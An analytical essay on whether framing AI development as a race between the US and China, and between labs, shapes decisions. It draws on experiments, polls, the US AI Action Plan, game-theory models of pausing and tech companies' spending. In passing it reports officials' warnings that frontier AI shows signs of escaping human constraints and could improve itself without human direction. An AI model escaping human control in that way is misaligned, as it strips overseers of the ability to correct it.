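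Armstrong and Collopy tested the effect of competitive position by telling participants how their company would stand relative to its competitor, while keeping the money on offer to the company the same. They also examined the records of 20 large American companies and found that those pursuing market share tended to earn lower returns on investment than those pursuing profit. That comparison is weaker evidence, because companies that are already struggling may set different goals.

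If AI executives behave like these participants, critics of race framing could be right that executives overspend but wrong about why. An executive who wants to beat OpenAI may spend too much even while knowing that the lead will last only three months. However, the participants gave up imaginary profits, while an executive who gives up real ones has to answer to shareholders. People also overspend in experiments where they pay real money to compete for a prize.

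### The survey experiment on an AI arms race

The closest thing to a direct test on AI comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a research group at the University of Oxford. It published the results in January 2019. The polling company YouGov supplied a sample of 2,000 American adults, and GovAI (2019) registered its analysis in advance. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, weapons and cyber operations. A quarter of the participants read nothing more. The others also read one of three messages:

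- The investment message reported calls for the government to spend much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which an official warned that China was on a path to "getting there first".
- The war-risk message warned that an arms race could cause catastrophic accidents, and quoted Elon Musk on competition for AI superiority as the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on the dangers of AI and its potential to do good.

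Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The percentages below come from GovAI's *Appendix B*. The remaining participants were neutral or didn't know.

| Message | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% |
| Investment | 47.8% | 17.0% |
| War risk | 46.1% | 19.8% |
| Common humanity | 49.7% | 12.9% |

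The investment message did not raise support for investment. The war-risk message lowered average support by 27%, but the absolute change was small, from about 0.61 to about 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six. GovAI's *Executive summary* calls this a slight decrease.

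Even this small effect is hard to interpret, because the common-humanity message contained an identical paragraph about catastrophic accidents and had no detectable effect. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or chance may account for part of it.

A bigger problem with using the experiment as evidence about race framing is that all four groups read that an arms race was beginning, and the question itself mentioned falling behind China. The opening paragraph may have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded by talk of a race, or no one. To find out, GovAI would have needed a fifth group that read about the same Chinese and American spending without any mention of a race. The experiment does suggest that once people have heard there is a race, urging them to win it has little further effect.

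Participants also didn't treat competition and cooperation as opposites. About half of those who read no further message wanted more military investment, and about half wanted the United States to work hard at cooperating with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Across the whole sample, the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

Worry about AI also doesn't reliably reduce support for using it in the armed forces. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason for campaigners not to assume that frightening people about an arms race will turn them against it.

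### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. Each participant acted as a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

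Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the two players chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But at the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

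These rules give a large reward for a tiny lead. In a nine-round game where both players always choose Safe, each gets 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and, unless there is a setback, collects 110.4 points while the other gets 8.6. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the leader's expected total is about 99. The other player can restore the tie by also choosing Unsafe once, for an expected total of 54.

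Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe as often as people facing 60%, and a separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. For players who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level with their rival, the rival's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds of choosing Unsafe next.

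That estimate depends on the statistical method. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to use a kind of analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start. In that kind of analysis, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). They caution that none of these associations isolates the effect of one player's move on the next.

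The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, although the paper's title is based on it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of that player choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern did not appear among leaders who had just chosen Unsafe.

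These results show that people often match a rival's risky move when the rules make matching profitable, as they did here and would have done whatever the game was called. They can't show whether the metaphor changes decisions, because every participant read the same description of the task, or whether competition does, because everyone had a rival and the same prize to win.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) reports how seven language models played the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but more than half of its games fit none of the common patterns of play the researchers identified. The human games covered all eleven patterns, while most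 of the models kept to a few. These differences make the models poor substitutes for human participants in research on AI races.

Pham and colleagues also came close to running the missing experiment on framing when they gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the same game with eight different stories. The share of Unsafe choices differed by as much as 34 percentage points between a story and the plain version. But the model worked out the new state of play correctly in only 12.5% of tests, so it clearly didn't follow the game. The differences also disappeared when the researchers swapped the letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe, so the meaning of the stories is very unlikely to have caused them. Giving the stories to human players, who do understand the game, would be a good test of race framing.

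### What polls ask people to give up

Americans say they want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a competition the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, suggests less enthusiasm. 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all.

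Neither question mentioned a trade-off. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that politicians often cite the race with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly, so other pollsters have asked people to choose between stricter rules and a lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll of 2,702 registered voters by the firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might let China take the lead. In an earlier poll by the same firm, most voters wanted to keep America's lead, and most also wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

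Swartz gives no exact percentages for these majorities, so it is hard to judge how firm they are. A March 2026 poll found that safeguards on AI were more popular than leading China in technology, but the group that paid for it represents artists whose work AI threatens (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, which include the two countries said to be racing.

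These polls are consistent with one another. Most people like the idea of leading but care more about other things. RAND didn't ask whether people support spending or deregulation, so a politician who cites its figure as a mandate for either is misusing it. It would also be a mistake to cite the Change Research polls against spending, because voters were choosing between leadership and safety, and spending wasn't part of the question.

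Pew's figures also give some reason to doubt that people want to win because they fear being behind. Although 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI and only 12% think the United States is, fewer than half consider American leadership very important. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call it very important (54% against 34%), but they are also more likely to think America is ahead (17% against 9%). The same is true of men compared with women. Attitudes to China may matter more than anything about AI. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership.

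### Executives and ministers

Hardly any of the people in these studies had ever set a national budget or approved a data centre, but wording affects politicians' decisions too. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018). The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the researchers worded the options, and they were more inclined than ordinary citizens to keep putting money into a failing project. People who set budgets and approve data centres know the subject, have advisers and see many descriptions of the same problem, but these advantages may not make them harder to sway.

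Role-playing games provide more direct evidence about decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on games in which players run governments and AI companies. Races broke out between companies, between states, and between state-backed companies. Players in government roles tended to focus on competition with China, while those in lab roles tended to focus on developing AI quickly. But the games give players rivals and large rewards for powerful AI, so they can't separate the effect of the word "race" from the effect of the situation.

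Real decision-makers also differ from participants in that they often choose the frame themselves. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. An official who says "race" to win a budget already wanted the money, and the word has to persuade whoever approves it, who has probably heard it hundreds of times. Repetition might make a frame much stronger than a single paragraph in an experiment, or it might make people stop noticing it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show which happens.

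For now, it's reasonable to expect the word "race" alone to have a modest effect on experienced people with real money at stake, and a larger one when they have to guess what a rival will do. There is better evidence that people respond to a rival's results and moves, which executives would still see if everyone stopped using the word. Researchers could settle more of this by giving officials or executives the same budget decision and the same facts about rivals, and varying only whether the briefing describes a race. They should also ask participants how long they expect a lead to last. None of the studies here measured that, so they don't test whether race framing makes people treat a temporary prize as a permanent one.

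## How governments reason when they think they are in a race

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 starts from the claim that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, then sets out more than 90 federal actions, by the White House's count (2025). CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints much of the text with comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the plan's introduction, the administration promises that the winner will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". It also expects new drugs, materials and forms of education, which it says would together bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance.

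Most of these benefits don't depend on winning. A drug that an American laboratory discovers with AI cures just as many Americans if Chinese laboratories have equally good AI. Military advantage and influence over standards do depend on a country's relative position. According to the Plan, they go to whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", but a country can have the largest one year and not the next. The administration compares AI to the space race but doesn't name anything that would end the AI race.

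The administration did consider the risk that adversaries would copy American AI. It wants to turn America's present advantage into an "enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", a passage repeated in the government's web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*. Officials therefore seem to think that policy has to create a lasting lead, a more careful view than critics of race framing usually attribute to them.

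### Which decisions need the race

Most of the Plan's measures have ordinary justifications. The race premise mainly affects how much the government will give up to get results sooner.

Regulation is the clearest example of this. President Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. The Plan also calls for identifying federal rules that hinder AI, reviewing past consumer-protection cases against AI companies, and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS sees the last proposal as a substitute for the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress had just rejected. Vice President Vance gave an ordinary reason for light regulation, arguing that heavy rules protect established companies and hold back a promising technology. The R Street Institute, a free-market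 think tank, likewise objects to a "fear-based, over-regulatory vision" in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

A government should repeal a rule that does more harm than good, whether or not it has a rival. It needs to argue that it is in a race only to justify repealing rules that would otherwise be worth keeping, and then it also has to show that those rules slow the country down. The Plan attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, so some rules might speed adoption up.

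Fast permits and subsidies depend least on the premise of a race. The administration wants to exempt many data centres from environmental review, open federal land to them and expand the electricity grid. It also keeps the office that subsidises chip factories, on condition that taxpayers get a good return. American power capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, according to the Plan, and new power stations would be useful to homes and factories even if demand for AI fell short. Competition with China is a reason to hurry, but the government hasn't let it override its other priorities. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS warns that the administration's tariffs could cancel out the benefit of faster permits.

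Export controls cost American chipmakers sales, so they make sense only if a rival's loss counts as a gain. A government can believe this without thinking that either side will win for good. Governments that expected no permanent winner have long refused to sell advanced weapons to their adversaries.

The race premise also doesn't determine which controls a government chooses. The Biden and Trump administrations both believed the US was in a race with China, but they differed over what winning meant. Biden's officials restricted China's access to chips and finished with a January 2025 framework for access to computing power worldwide. Trump rescinded the framework and promoted exports of American chips, models and software. His AI Action Plan still calls for tracking the location of advanced chips and for new controls on parts of chipmaking machines, but it came after his administration reversed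 its policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

The armed forces section of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, calls for the United States to "aggressively adopt" AI to keep its military preeminence. Preeminence is relative, so this goal assumes a rival. Yet several of the measures would make sense without one. The Pentagon would automate office work, which could save money in any case, and arrange priority access to computing power for emergencies. The assumption of a rival matters more when commanders decide how much to test a new system before using it. The administration wants systems that are both secure and quickly adopted, and these aims can conflict.

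### The case for staying ahead

Defenders of the Plan don't have to believe that anyone can hold a permanent lead in AI. A lead of a few months could be decisive if a war began during those months, or if the leader used them to find and repair weaknesses in its networks before an enemy exploited them. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into warfare fastest wins. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that democracies develop AI quickly together, deny rivals the necessary chips, and then use their lead to offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they become liberal democracies.

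Influence over standards could outlast a technical lead, because replacing a system that a whole country uses is expensive. The administration accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Chilukuri points out that the Chinese company Huawei often won contracts for 4G and 5G networks by selling equipment, financing and support as one package. A government that has bought such a network may keep it for years after competitors match it. This is a good answer to the argument about copying, but it applies better to chips and data centres than to models, because customers can usually switch models far more easily than they can replace a telephone network.

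China is the clearest example of the harm in depending on a rival. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in the Communist Party journal Red Flag Manuscript, Yang Jianlei acknowledges that other countries still control the supply of high-end training chips and that foreign companies dominate the main software frameworks. American export controls have turned this dependence into a constraint on Chinese labs. An American official who has watched that happen can reasonably want to avoid the same position.

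But the same reasoning applies to America's allies. Chilukuri reports that foreign governments worry Washington will use their dependence on American technology as leverage, as it has done in trade. The more openly the United States seeks dominance, the more reason its allies have to build or buy alternatives, and the Plan depends on those allies as customers.

### Trading regulation for a lead

A lead can be worth having and still cost too much. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes this argument about safety rules in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". The article takes national security as the goal and asks whether the sacrifice achieves it. For that to happen, three things must be true:

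- Extra speed must produce a lasting lead.
- Regulation must slow innovation substantially.
- Getting ahead without safeguards must make the country safer.

Abiri rejects the arguments for giving up safeguards to win the race. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained this way soon disappears. Well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and encourage them to innovate. Racing without safeguards also spreads dangerous capabilities, including help with making biological weapons, to the adversaries the country fears. When each government deregulates because others might, all of them become more vulnerable.

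One objection is that rapid catching up can also be an argument against regulation. A rule that slows America by four months would leave it ahead if its lead were two years, but behind if its lead were three months. Abiri could reply that a country that falls behind can copy too, and so won't stay behind for long. That reply works for products on public sale, but less well for a military system that a rival keeps secret.

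Abiri's evidence that regulation needn't slow innovation comes largely from environmental law, which may be a poor guide to AI. One review Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. If AI rules are similar, the case for repealing them is weak, but their burden probably varies a great deal. A duty to report accidents might delay a lab by days, while a ban on training larger models would stop it. A government that takes the race seriously should still estimate how much delay each rule causes and how much harm it prevents, because a general belief in speed isn't enough to decide which rules to repeal.

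### The companies behind the frame

Much of the pressure to see AI as a race has come from companies that wanted something from the government. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Scale AI's Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI War". Scale AI had signed a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022.

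Companies have also used the race frame against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would let China take the lead. Meta funded a group that ran similar advertisements in 2025. When the administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. After the Plan appeared, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected endorsements from business leaders, including Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who praised the Plan's "clear" mission to win.

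People who profit from a claim can still be right about it. An arms manufacturer that warns of an invasion may be exaggerating to sell weapons, but the threat may also be real. A financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, and to distrust the remedies people recommend more than the threats they describe. Anthropic and Nvidia hold incompatible positions on what the race requires. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which does, says that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.

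Critics of the race frame have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, research organisations that appear to have influenced Biden's China policy. Tracing everyone's interests is useful but can't show whether China is racing.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can frighten each other into a contest without any lobbying. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It might work like this:

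1. The United States builds an AI system to find weaknesses in its own computer networks. No world government will protect it, so it protects itself.
2. The system could also find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and China has no reliable way to check how the Americans will use it.
3. China builds a similar system for its own protection.
4. The United States can't be sure of China's purpose either. It takes the Chinese system as proof of hostile intentions and builds a stronger one.

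Both countries have spent more and feel less safe, although neither wanted to attack. Each faced a dilemma because doing nothing would also have been dangerous. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, each would have been content to leave things as they were if it could have been sure the other would do the same.

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less secure, is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition because people can use the same chips to run a customer-service system or design a weapon, and the same model to repair a software flaw or exploit it.

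Reassurance can solve the problem only if neither side is seeking supremacy, so the Plan's talk of dominance undermines it. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the administration released the Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said that the Plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

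Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned that talk of a race for decisive advantage could become self-fulfilling. Americans say that China is racing and act accordingly, China responds to protect itself, and its response then seems to prove the Americans right. The remark in Shanghai supports this, but it is only one anecdote. Yang's article, which argues that outside pressure can stimulate innovation and push China to develop its own technology, describes a reaction to American actions rather than to race talk. Chip controls would have that effect whatever officials called them. China's 2017 plan also came before American companies and officials began talking regularly about a race, so race talk didn't create the rivalry, though it may well have made the rivalry harder to limit.

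### What China appears to want

China's published plans concentrate on spreading AI through the economy, and Chinese writers and officials describe the technology in similarly practical terms. Yang calls AI a new "production tool" and dismisses the idea that it is a form of digital life. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Countries that adopt electricity sooner grow richer, but none of them wins a race that the others lose.

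China still cares about its position. Yang says the country must move from following to leading, and praises the state's ability to concentrate resources on important technologies. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, Zhou (2026) describes governments everywhere competing fiercely for AI as a key to the future.

The Chinese state's actions also don't look like a secret rush to build AGI. Transformer found no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a large state project would need. Zhou notes that Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu all released the weights of leading models in 2026, including Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. A government that saw such models as decisive weapons would be unlikely to let companies give them away.

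Spending is harder to interpret because Chinese labs, which invest far less than American ones, also have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Their budgets don't show what they would do with more of both. There are also exceptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that opponents of a pause cite Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for reaching superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

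China's public language about the dangers of AI changed markedly in 2026. In an interview, Zhang's *AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), AI Safety Connect co-founder Nicolas Miailhe said that China published a new version of its AI safety framework in September that names loss of control as a risk. On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on the challenges of governing AI. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival.

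Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen three days after the essay and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

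The essay doesn't call for slowing down. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries' export controls and exclusive clubs for destroying the trust that joint work on military AI and risk assessment would need. The final part, which Qiushi's website (求是网) reprinted as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposes that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. China's leaders may have become more worried about the danger, but Chinese labs are still working towards the capability that causes it. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

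### When pausing is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues calculated how much a government has to fear losing control of AI before pausing is in its own interest. In their May 2026 model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both sides by an amount *C*. A paused state develops safely but more slowly. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so *W* measures how much winning matters.

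Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and *Q* the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. *B* is the advantage gained by racing against a paused rival. It equals (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. A state then does better by pausing under these conditions:

- If its rival pauses, *C* must be at least *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^−*B*) × *Q* − 1.
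- If its rival races, *C* must be at least *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds for *C*, in multiples of the value of a safe win:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, low uncertainty** (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, more uncertainty** (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
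| **Smaller prize, low uncertainty** (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't. A large lead can also cause the frontrunner to pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of winning.

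The upper threshold depends on the generous assumption that a paused state can still win. In the top row of the model, it beats a racing rival 18% of the time. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, as it did in the earlier example of two countries building superintelligence, racing would always be the better reply to a racing rival. The model therefore supports a joint pause that both sides can verify more strongly than it supports stopping alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, objects that a one-sided halt would give China an enormous advantage, and the model gives little reason to dismiss that worry.

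Roussel and colleagues see limited room for a moratorium at present, but they think governments increasingly recognise the danger. Part of their evidence is Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. The Qiushi essay and Britain's call for an international agreement are newer evidence for their view.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and asked governments to agree that humans must always keep control. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

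- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

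Unlike the American Plan, which starts from a prize for one country, Burnham starts from a loss that every country would share. Countries could keep developing AI under the compact, so governments would give up less by joining it than by joining a moratorium. Independent checks might also give each government some of the information about its rivals that a joint pause would require. But Britain has no lead to risk, and the compact would achieve little without the United States and China. Miailhe doubts that either would slow down if the other refused to, and suggests that they begin by jointly monitoring and responding to AI safety incidents.

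## How labs and investors reason when they think they are in a race

According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the vast majority of spending on AI data centres and chips comes from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. As of June, forecasts for 2026 totalled about $755 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives newer forecasts for all but Oracle, based on the companies' October results.

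| $ billion | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, June paper | 2026, October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| **Alphabet** | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| **Microsoft** | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| **Meta** | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| **Oracle** | 5 | 21 | 65 | – |

Excluding Oracle, the forecast has risen from $690 billion to $720–740 billion. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

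Some of this money has nothing to do with AI (Amazon's total includes warehouses, for example), but the scale is still unusual. Wachter and Wachter put the 2026 forecast at 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. The true share is somewhat lower, because the companies also build abroad.

### The asymmetry argument

Executives often defend these sums by comparing the risks of spending too much and too little, rather than by predicting that they will win. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a July 2024 earnings call that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing, partly because Google could find other uses for spare capacity. Mark Zuckerberg conceded in a September 2025 podcast interview that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought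 it riskier to build as if superintelligence were five years away and then see it arrive in three.

By 2026 Alphabet was justifying its spending more by demand from customers it already had. Its president, Ruth Porat, told a Fortune conference in October that demand exceeded the computing capacity Alphabet could offer, and that a company has to invest early because "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity was arriving faster than that.

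Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend an extra $100 billion on data centres. If it builds them and demand for AI is weak, it loses $60 billion after reusing or selling some of what it built. If it doesn't build them and demand is strong, it misses $40 billion of profit for every year it stays behind. The table gives the cost of each mistake in billions of dollars.

| | Demand is strong | Demand is weak |
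|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 0 | 60 |
| **Don't build** | 40 × years behind | 0 |

If *p* is the chance of strong demand, the company should build when *p* × 40 × (years behind) is greater than (1 − *p*) × 60. How confident it has to be depends heavily on how long it would take to catch up:

| Time spent behind | Cost of being late | Build if strong demand is at least this likely |
|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | $20 billion | 75% |
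| **2 years** | $80 billion | 43% |
| **10 years** | $400 billion | 13% |

The resale value of the data centres makes less difference. If they were worthless, so that over-building cost the full $100 billion, the three percentages would rise to 83%, 56% and 20%. The yearly loss matters a lot because it is multiplied by the length of the delay. At $120 billion a year, a company that expected to be six months behind would need only a 50% chance of strong demand.

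The asymmetry argument is therefore sound only if a late company would stay behind for years rather than months. A company that falls behind on models can catch up faster by copying the leader, but one that hasn't secured land, electricity and chips may have to wait years for them. The argument is therefore more convincing for data centres and power supplies than for an expensive training run whose result rivals will soon match.

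Alphabet's and Meta's own results give reasons not to hurry, even with data centres. Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If customers took three years to arrive, half the useful life of that equipment would be gone, so Pichai's spare capacity protects Alphabet only against a short delay in demand. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. Efficiency gains of that size favour whoever builds later, since the same hardware will then serve many more customers.

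The argument also assumes that the company can survive over-investing. Alphabet could survive losing $60 billion, but a young lab could not. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei addresses whether Anthropic invests too little in computing power, given that he expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. He answers that a lab can go bankrupt if it buys capacity in anticipation of revenue that arrives even a year late. So someone can expect transformative AI very soon and still think over-investing is the worse mistake.

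### Four reasons to spend

Heavy spending looks much the same from outside whatever the reason for it. A company might spend to win what it believes is a lasting prize, to defend its existing business, to secure the option to expand later if demand appears, or to satisfy its shareholders and staff. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would make the company spend less.

| Motive | What should reduce spending |
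|---|---|
| **A lasting prize** | Evidence that rivals soon match whatever the leader achieves |
| **Defence of an existing business** | Evidence that AI is not drawing customers away from it |
| **An option on uncertain demand** | Weaker orders, while the company can still cancel its contracts |
| **Pressure from shareholders or staff** | Falling share prices after spending increases, or recruits who care less about computing power |

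Google has a search business to defend. Its search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Investors fear that people will ask AI systems the questions they used to type into Google. Search brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, so Google could reasonably spend a great deal to keep those customers even if it expected every rival to have equally good AI. Such defensive spending doesn't depend on a permanent lead, so the risk of being copied is a weak argument against it.

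An option is valuable because its holder can walk away. Some data-centre leases have exit clauses, but Alphabet has also made commitments that may be hard to get out of. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These commitments run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Unless Alphabet can cancel or resell much of what it has ordered, it has done much more than buy an option.

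Shareholders don't seem to be demanding more spending, at least at Alphabet. Its shares fell by more than 6% the day after it raised its spending forecast in July, and by almost 13% after its October results, yet it kept the forecast and said it would spend significantly more in 2027. The July fall is the better evidence, because in October investors were also reacting to disappointing earnings and the slowdown in search. Alphabet's founders hold most of the votes, so they can ignore a falling share price, which many executives can't do.

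Staff may have more influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits had done so, the other companies almost always took much more interest in the practice. These were responsible practices, but the same pressure could work for anything researchers want, including more chips for their experiments. A lab might then buy computing power partly to keep its best people. Records of why researchers change jobs would help show how often this happens.

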